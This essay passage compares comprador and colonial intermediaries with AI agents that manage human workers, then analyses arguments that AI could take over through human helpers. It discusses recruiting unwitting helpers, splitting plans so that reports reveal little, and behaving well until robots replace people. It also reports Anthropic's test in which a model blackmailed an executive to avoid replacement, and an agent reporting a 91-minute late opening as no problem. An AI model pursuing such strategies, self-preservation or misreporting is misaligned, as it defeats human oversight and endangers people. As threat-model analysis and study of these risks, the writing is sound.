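Trading houses also tolerated moderate cheating, but for a different reason. Punishing a comprador who brought in business cost them money. In 1871 Jardine, Matheson's manager in Shanghai discovered that the firm's comprador, Tang Jingxing, had used native bank orders belonging to the firm to prop up banks in which he had a share. The firm kept him on because he was bringing it cargo and Chinese investors for its steamships, and it would have lost both by dismissing him. Swire's London office reasoned similarly about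 its comprador in 1921.

Luna had no such reason to be lenient, because the shop hardly needed this employee, who was causing it to lose opening hours. Luna's tolerance seems to come from how companies train their models, as Anthropic suggested about Claudius, the agent that gave away stock in its office shop. A company can retrain a model, so the leniency may not last. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more profit in the lab's tests, and Barmann quotes him as worrying that companies increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. An operator that wants a profit has a reason to choose such a model. The cameras are already there, so the employees would notice the change immediately.

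### Records of the manager

At a trading house, the only full account of the comprador's dealings was in his own books, which his employer could not read. At Andon Market, the lab can read everything Luna writes. News Anyway reports that a separate program continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks them. Staff can then step in on Slack. Because the messages were still there, the lab could count the late arrivals Luna had failed to record. A human manager who quietly excused a friend would have left much less evidence.

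However, the records have gaps. When the shop opened 91 minutes late one morning, Luna wrote that there was no problem, and somebody had to compare this with the time the door actually opened. The lateness also continued for months despite the alerts. Perhaps the alerts did not cover the handbook, or perhaps the lab let the lateness continue because it wanted to know how long Luna would take. An ordinary shopkeeper who had handed a business to an agent might never have checked.

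Outsiders can use the records too. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers with five or more staff to keep for four years the data from automated systems that help make decisions about employees. A woman who suspected that Luna had paid her less because of her sex could therefore ask for the messages in which it set her wage. If a human manager had set it, she might have to prove what he had been thinking. But an operator with something to hide has good reason to keep as little as possible, and if nobody admits to running an agent, the worker has no employer to ask.

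Andon Labs may soon hold records of many more businesses. In September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent that other people can put in charge of a company, with access to the company's email, telephone and bank account. Slashdot reports that Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. The lab watched Luna closely because Luna was its experiment, but a customer who joins Pion to save himself work will probably watch its agent less closely.

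### Ways of leaving

Tang Jingxing had better alternatives to his job than almost any comprador before him. He had gone to a missionary school in Hong Kong, interpreted for the colonial government there and worked in the Shanghai customs house before becoming Jardine's chief comprador in Shanghai in 1863. Over the next ten years he traded on his own account and persuaded other Chinese merchants to invest in foreign-managed steamships. In 1873 Li Hongzhang, one of the most powerful officials in China, put him in charge of the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which was meant to win back coastal shipping from the foreign lines.

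Jardine's thus lost its comprador to a competitor that wanted him for what he had learned at Jardine's. The firm replaced him with his brother, Tang Maozhi, but could not take back the departed comprador's contacts or his knowledge of how a foreign shipping business worked. Four years later the competitor bought the entire fleet of the steamship line that the American house Russell & Co. had run from Shanghai. Cheng Kuanying left Swire for the same company in 1882.

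Such openings also weakened firms' hold on the compradors who stayed, because a comprador who could take his investors to a Chinese company had less to lose if he was dismissed. The firm could raise his pay, watch him more closely or put up with more cheating. Closer watching was difficult, and Jardine's had already put up with a good deal over the bank orders.

A protégé in Morocco had a lot to lose by leaving. An agreement of 1863 between France and the sultan described protection as individual and temporary, and a broker who stopped working for a French merchant went back under the sultan's tax collectors and courts. Some of those officials would remember how he had defied them. The imaginary broker earlier in this comparison valued protection at 400 dollars a year. If he expected to keep it for ten years, he stood to lose 4,000 dollars, so a 5 per cent chance of losing it would deter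 him from cheating for 200. The threat worked less well in practice, because the merchant lost the money when a broker cheated, but only the consul could withdraw the protection.

A clerk at Andon Market can leave more easily than either man. He gives up no special legal protection by resigning, because he has only the protections of any California employee. If Luna gives him an unlawful order, he can complain to Andon Labs' staff or the state's Labor Commissioner, and California law forbids his employer to punish him for it. He can also sue the lab. But he takes very little with him. Customers know the shop, suppliers deal with Luna, and Luna keeps the messages in which he explained how things worked. Tang kept his contacts when he left Jardine's, whereas most of the clerk's stay in Luna's files.

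He is also easy to replace, so he gains little by threatening to leave. A person on RentAHuman has even less bargaining power. But the agent has little power over such workers either, so they can refuse an order they don't like and lose only a day's pay.

Someone who has signed a lease for an agent with no operator is in a worse position, because he still owes the rent after he stops taking the agent's orders. The agent could keep him by paying the rent each month only as long as he went on helping. It would then have the sort of hold on him that a consul had on a protégé, except that the agent would have created the danger it was protecting him from.

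### Rules on automated management

American law mostly deals with AI managers by holding employers to their ordinary duties. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes the claims workers can bring, including discrimination claims over automated hiring and wrongful termination claims over automated dismissal. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal agency's complaint that its software had automatically rejected older applicants.

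*Mobley v. Workday* may matter more for agents like Luna. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, sent more than a hundred applications through hiring systems that run on Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and in 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. The distinction between employer and software supplier hardly matters at Andon Market, because Andon Labs is both. If a bakery puts Pion in charge of its staff, the two will be separate companies, and an applicant the agent rejects might be able to sue either.

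California's legislature passed a more direct rule in 2025, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have forbidden employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system, and required them to tell workers about such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, arguing that its notice requirements were unfocused and its restrictions too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a revised version in 2026 that kept the ban on dismissal by software alone.

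The state's privacy regulator also has rules that took effect in January 2026, though companies have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A company that lets software replace human judgement in hiring, pay or dismissal will have to tell the people affected beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules do not apply to most small businesses, so an AI-run corner shop would usually be exempt.

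All of these rules depend on how much a human has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. They sued under the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that their role had been little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers.

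Andon Labs would probably pass this test, since its researchers knew the record, questioned Luna's first proposal and could have refused the second. An operator who approves each of an agent's recommendations with one click might fail it. The test makes it safer to have somebody who knows the employee and has time to disagree, but that reduces the saving that makes an AI manager attractive.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or to end the contract. The platform must give the worker written reasons and answer any request for a review within two weeks. Platforms also may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations.

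The data protection law covers Mona's baristas in Stockholm, but the directive does not, because a café is not a labour platform. It is less clear whether the directive covers RentAHuman. It applies to platforms that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. RentAHuman lets its clients choose the worker and judge the proof, so it could argue that it does not organise the work. If national courts accept that argument, a worker in Porto whose photograph an agent has wrongly rejected will have no right under the directive to have a human look at it.

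## Scale, and human helpers in arguments about AI takeover

Andon Market has had only a few human staff, and clients had filled fewer than 300 places on RentAHuman when Mehta and Deshkumar counted them. Some writers expect AI systems to gain control of human affairs with the help of people they pay, persuade or trick. That would probably take many more intermediaries than any AI agent has had so far. The history of the compradors gives some idea of what limits the number of intermediaries.

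### How many compradors there were

Yen-p'ing Hao estimated that there were about 250 compradors in 1854, 700 in 1870 and 20,000 in 1900. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the number of employers. Gentz (2020), in *Bridging in Shanghai's Commercial Revolution*, counts 672 foreign firms in the treaty ports in 1896, which would mean about 30 compradors each. Butterfield & Swire, one of the largest, had only a few at any time. The total for 1900 probably includes assistants, upcountry buyers and men who had left the job.

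Counting firms, by contrast, can give too low a total, because Gentz assumes at least one comprador per firm and can miss additional compradors at large firms. He also cites the historian Kaori Abe, who put the number of compradors in Hong Kong at 39 in 1867, 76 in 1870 and 95 in 1881. Even if there were 20,000 compradors in 1900, that was only one for every 20,000 people in China.

A new comprador needed capital for his deposit, contacts among Chinese merchants and a foreign firm with a vacancy. The guarantee system also limited the number of compradors, because an established comprador could guarantee only as many newcomers as his fortune could cover. If he was worth 50,000 dollars and each guarantee put 10,000 at risk, he could safely back five.

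The growth after 1870 came largely from employers' demand for compradors. Gentz attributes it to the recovery of trade after the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that ended in 1864, and to foreign firms' move into shipping, insurance and banking. The telegraph also raised demand. A customs commissioner in Shanghai complained that it let people trade with almost no capital, and every small firm that opened as a result needed someone to deal with its Chinese customers. Compradors' earnings then attracted more candidates.

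### What would limit an AI system

An AI agent that hires strangers for errands does not require deposits, sureties or good connections from them. Its most obvious limit is money. The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna would pay for 4,000 errands at RentAHuman's median price of $25, or for one employee at $2,500 a month for 40 months. At that wage, a lasting staff of a thousand would cost $2.5 million a month, which the agent would have to earn, steal or persuade somebody to give it.

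The time needed to check work limited a trading house such as Jardine, Matheson more than it limits an AI agent, which can be copied. If a person needs three minutes to compare a photograph with its instructions, checking 4,000 photographs takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Two hundred copies of an AI system working at the same speed would finish in an hour.

Karnofsky, then a senior figure at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made copying central to his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He expected that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds. That is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies running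 for one year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the number would be about three million.

Making more copies of an AI would do little to relieve its shortage of money. If each of 317 million copies paid a person for one 25-dollar errand, the total would be nearly eight billion dollars. Somebody also has to pay for the copies' computing power, and at Andon Market the bill for the models was about as large as the shop's sales.

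Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. The forged board minutes, for example, fooled both the agent that ran the Wall Street Journal's vending machine and the agent that supervised it. A trick that works on one copy of an AI system may work on all of them, whereas a merchant who found a way to cheat one comprador had to start again with the next. The developer could also switch off every copy in an afternoon, at least while they ran on its computers.

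The more people an AI hires, the harder it is to avoid attention from the authorities. Four thousand small payments to strangers in forty countries look much like money laundering, and banks have to report payments they find suspicious. The operators of a site like RentAHuman can also see every job an account has ordered, even though each worker sees only one.

### Ruling through local people

European empires needed far more local help than the trading houses did, because they had to govern. In the 1930s the Indian Civil Service, which ran British India, had little more than a thousand officers for over 300 million people. Ronald Robinson, a British historian, argued in *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972) that so few officials could rule so many people because local people did most of the ruling. He thought empires began where Europeans found chiefs, landlords, officials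 and merchants who would work with them, and that the kind of collaborators available shaped the empires.

In Robinson's account, a collaborator had to keep two bargains at once, one with the Europeans and one with his own people. He gave the Europeans taxes, labour or order, and they gave him money, office or support against his rivals. But he could deliver only while his people obeyed him, so he had to protect enough of their interests to keep their loyalty. A governor who demanded too much ruined the collaborator's standing at home and so made him less useful. Nationalist movements won by drawing away one group of collaborators after another, and colonial rule ended when the Europeans had none left. Gandhi had made the point more bluntly in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), where he wrote that the English had not taken India and that Indians had given it to them.

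Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, concede that Robinson's thesis may partly have been a truism, though one that most earlier historians had ignored. They object that he drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised and focused mostly on elites. They also stress violence. When cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to force it, and some of the documents in which local rulers consented to European rule were obtained by force. So the fact that people worked for an empire is poor evidence that they had made a bargain with it.

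They also differ from him on why colonial rule ended. They argue that a main cause of decolonisation was the decision, in the late nineteenth century, to replace chiefs and other traditional collaborators with a bureaucracy, which made the colonial state lose touch with its subjects. On this view, the Europeans themselves got rid of many of their most useful collaborators because they believed they could manage without them.

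Colin Newbury, another historian, preferred to describe these as relationships between patrons and clients, and the Europeans were not always the patrons. Bührer and colleagues think this description fits early encounters best. The court of Hyderabad, a state in southern India, saw the first British envoys as possible clients or auxiliaries. The envoys had to follow its forms of diplomacy, and the ruler, the Nizam, wanted troops in return for his cooperation. Today's AI agents are closer to those envoys than to a viceroy, since they operate on the terms of the companies, offices and banks they write to.

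### The argument that an AI system could take over through people

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Many people find it implausible because software has no hands. The usual reply can be set out as an argument:

1. An AI system that sought control would need human hands at the start.
2. It could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.
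3. Enough of them would comply without seeing the whole plan.

If these premises hold, an AI system's lack of a body would not protect anyone. Whether the system would want control is a separate dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave the shortest version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, a very capable AI system emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI system is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble themselves into tiny factories that need no people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a longer story about an AI system called Sable, which gets money over the internet and works through people before it has machines of its own. They say the details are guesses, and compare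 the situation to chess, where one can be sure of losing to a much stronger player without being able to predict the moves.

Karnofsky's version of the argument does not rely on astonishing inventions. He imagines AI systems that are about as capable as people but very numerous, and that can recruit human allies by manipulating them, threatening them, or sincerely promising them better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. He argued that "something with human-like skills", as numerous as humanity and trying to disempower it, would threaten civilisation. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he defended the claim that AI systems might take over even if they were no smarter than people.

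### How many hands it would need

The number of helpers depends almost entirely on what technology the argument assumes the AI system can use. Yudkowsky's version needs one person with a beaker because it assumes that proteins from a commercial laboratory could build a general-purpose factory. Nobody knows whether that is possible. Karnofsky doesn't rely on it, so his AI systems need people to do much more for them.

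In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered the objection that AI systems lack bodies by arguing that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars and speed up the development of robots. He also doubted that control requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The barista in Stockholm does so, as did most of a trading house's tea growers. But people who act for absent strangers usually do so under contracts and courts, which the strangers rely on to get what they paid for.

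An AI system would also need human workers long after the first errands were finished. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. An AI system would not have to recruit any of them secretly, because they will go on making chips as long as someone pays their employer, but a government could stop the deliveries. A plan that begins with a few errands therefore still depends on whole industries continuing to supply the system, until robots can run them.

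### Pay, persuasion and deception

Criminals and spies already recruit people they have never met. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who had made contact with Russia's Wagner Group on Telegram, organised the attack with an accomplice and found others to carry it out for money. The case supports the claim that a distant principal can buy sabotage from strangers. It also suggests that doing so is risky for the principal, because the police caught the men and a court jailed Earl for 17 years in 2025.

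Persuasion looks less dependable over time. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems out-argued champion debaters, but most of their effect on opinion had faded months later. A brief change of mind is enough for an hour-long errand, but not for keeping a secret for a year. The people who spoke up for GPT-4o stayed loyal for months without being hired, though they acted in public and were defending a product that millions of others used.

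Models also make threats in some circumstances. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave very few options other than blackmail, and no real executive could resist or go to the police. The test is therefore evidence that a model may try blackmail, but not that it would work.

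### People who do not see the whole

In February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler. He died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank, which men posing as producers had paid them to practise on strangers. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges. If the women told the truth, they carried out an assassination without meaning to hurt anyone, after a few weeks of paid rehearsal.

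Large numbers of people can also help with a project without knowing its purpose. At its peak the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed around 130,000 people, and most did not know what they were making. Many of those who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what the machines did. They had good reason not to ask, because their government was at war and had told them the work was secret, whereas a stranger on the internet has no such authority.

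Keeping helpers ignorant also makes them less useful. A helper who knows only that he must leave a parcel at a certain door cannot decide what to do if the door is locked. An AI system that hides its purpose therefore has to foresee nearly every problem or keep answering questions, and the helper learns a little more from each answer.

Some people will help even when they understand what they are helping. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose forefathers had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. Bührer and colleagues call him and others like him collaborators in the full sense, because he could see that the East India Company was draining Bengal's wealth and did not expect it to learn how to govern. The third premise is therefore narrower than it has to be, since people also help with a plan they dislike because they think it will probably succeed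 anyway and want a place in it.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) compares AI takeover to three European conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean with a small fleet. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and more cunning can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with little information and its members quarrel. He argued that an AI system might do the same without being vastly superior to people.

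Readers objected that smallpox had devastated Mexico and Peru, and Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Disease does much less to explain Afonso's success, though he took ports and sea routes and never ruled India.

Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities besieged the Aztec capital with Cortés in 1521, and the Spaniards could not have taken it alone. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations and wanted them beaten, so Cortés did not have to hide that aim from them. They could not foresee how powerful the Spanish crown would be once the Aztecs were gone. An AI system might likewise find its best allies among people who want to use it against a rival company or country.

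*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores how Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI systems might turn on their employers in a realistic 2036. It tentatively concludes that he leaves out the likely geopolitical context and the messiness of real events. That is a fair complaint, but geopolitics could make a takeover either harder or easier. Governments that distrust each other watch each other's computing centres closely, but they are also the most likely to accept help from a dangerous ally.

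### Helpers as witnesses

Every helper is also someone who might go to the police. Suppose that each helper independently has the same small chance of reporting the job. The chance that at least one of n helpers reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is one helper's chance of doing so.

| Helpers | Each reports with chance 0.1% | Each reports with chance 1% | Each reports with chance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
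| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, made a more careful estimate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He calculated leak rates from three secrets that had come out, including the American surveillance programme PRISM. Even at his lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year, a secret shared by some 2,500 people would have a 5 per cent chance of coming out within five years. His data exclude plots that were never exposed, so his rate may be too high for successful plotters. It is probably much too low for strangers hired online, because his conspirators were mostly employees with careers to protect.

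A helper's report is useful only if somebody understands it. A man who tells the police in Porto that he earned nine euros for walking in circles gives them nothing to investigate. An unwitting helper can reveal only his own job, so each report would do less damage to an AI system that split a plan into pieces than to Grimes's conspirators. The danger to the system would come from records that link several jobs, such as those of a bank or a job site, or the developer's own logs. The North Korean handlers left Malaysia on the day of the killing, yet investigators soon connected them with the two women through airport cameras and interviews.

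Witnesses are a serious obstacle to an AI takeover plan that needs hundreds of people to do alarming things, but they are a much weaker obstacle if the plan needs only ten people to do dull tasks.

### Losing influence by not being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any plot or human recruits. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and writers needed readers. If AI systems can fill all these roles more cheaply, each institution can drift away from what people want even if everyone in it makes reasonable decisions.

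Taxes are the clearest case. A government that lives on income tax needs its citizens to work, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. A government that lived on the profits of AI companies would have less reason to, as is already the case in some oil states. Losses of income and political influence would then make each other worse, because people with less income have less influence on politics, and voters with less influence cannot easily protect their incomes. The paper argues that this process could end in a permanent loss of control.

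Compradors went through something like this when Mitsui's own staff learned to do the compradors' work. The firm dismissed Jin Yangsun because he had become an avoidable expense, not as part of a plot against him. Robinson's theory suggests why replacing everyone could be worse. Colonial subjects could bring an empire down by refusing to work with it, since it needed them, and empires that replaced chiefs with clerks still needed the clerks. A state or economy that needed nobody could ignore such a refusal.

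The argument's weak point is the inference that people who are not needed will have no influence. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet they benefit greatly from elections in many rich countries because they vote and own property. Institutions can therefore protect people who produce nothing. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who hope to draw a pension themselves, and that a state in which nobody worked would lack that support. The disagreement depends on whether votes and property rights last on their own or only as long as the people who have them could strike, refuse to pay or fight.

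Early evidence is limited. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Two of the team also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for these effects. Such potential was more common in conversations about relationships and increased over the period, and users rated the conversations that showed it more highly than others. The study concerns private dependence, so it cannot confirm a theory about taxes and labour, but it fits the claim that people may give up control willingly.

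### Coups with few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes takeovers led by humans rather than by AI systems. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and can fail if they refuse. In August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for Soviet hardliners, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

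"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that others then adopt, as if the comprador in every trading house answered to one hidden master. Or a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to capabilities that make a coup easy. The paper recommends independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, and sharing powerful systems among several parties.

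Amodei takes the danger seriously in his 2026 essay. He observes that present autocracies are limited because they need humans to carry out their orders, and many humans will refuse some of them. He includes AI companies among those who might misuse the power of AI, which is more credible because it is awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands", like those of soldiers and officials, that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. However, a company trains its model's values and can change them by retraining, while a conscript's conscience does not come from his commander. An insider planning a coup would presumably retrain the model first, so the instruction is much more useful if outsiders can check which model is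 running and how it behaves.

### How dependence affects speed

Relying on people slows a plan down, and copying the AI system does not remove all of the delay. If a plan has 20 physical steps that each take a person two days, and each step depends on the result of the last, the plan will take at least 40 days even with a million copies doing the thinking. Copies help only with steps that can be done at the same time. Building factories or power stations involves long chains of physical steps that must be done in order, while stealing money or computer files may not.

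A careful AI system would also have a reason to wait. If it openly tried to take over while people still ran the power stations, they could stop work, as colonial subjects did. It would do better to behave well until robots could replace them. Its dependence on people would then delay the attempt, and they would have little leverage by the time it came. Good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of good intentions, since an AI system that meant no harm would behave the same way.

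Time might still help the defenders. A commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong post arguing that superhuman AI is dangerous, pointed out that systems roughly as good as people might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. The superhuman systems would then arrive in a world already full of human-level AI, which complicates the argument that AI would take over. People could use the earlier systems to search bank records or job listings for the scattered pieces of a plot, though if those systems were also untrustworthy, they might help hide the plot.

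In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no takeover attempt to slow down. The pace depends on how fast companies and governments replace people, which could take decades, without anyone seizing power on a particular day. People would have the most influence early on, while a strike or a tax revolt could still hurt companies and governments.

Coups are fast when they happen, but the need for human cooperation prevents them or makes them fail until machines make up enough of the army, the police and the civil service. A country could reach that point without noticing if it automated each office for a separate, good reason. Keeping humans in the posts where a refusal would matter most would preserve the check, with some loss of efficiency.

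An ally who is no longer needed has to rely on the principal's goodwill. Spain rewarded Tlaxcala with privileges that included relief from tribute, and the Tlaxcalans spent generations petitioning the crown to respect those privileges. They could also turn to courts that might listen, but a person who helped an AI system in exchange for good treatment afterwards could not sue it. He would lose his bargaining power once the system no longer benefited from his help, so he would have to judge long before then, from its conduct while it still needed him, whether it would keep its word.
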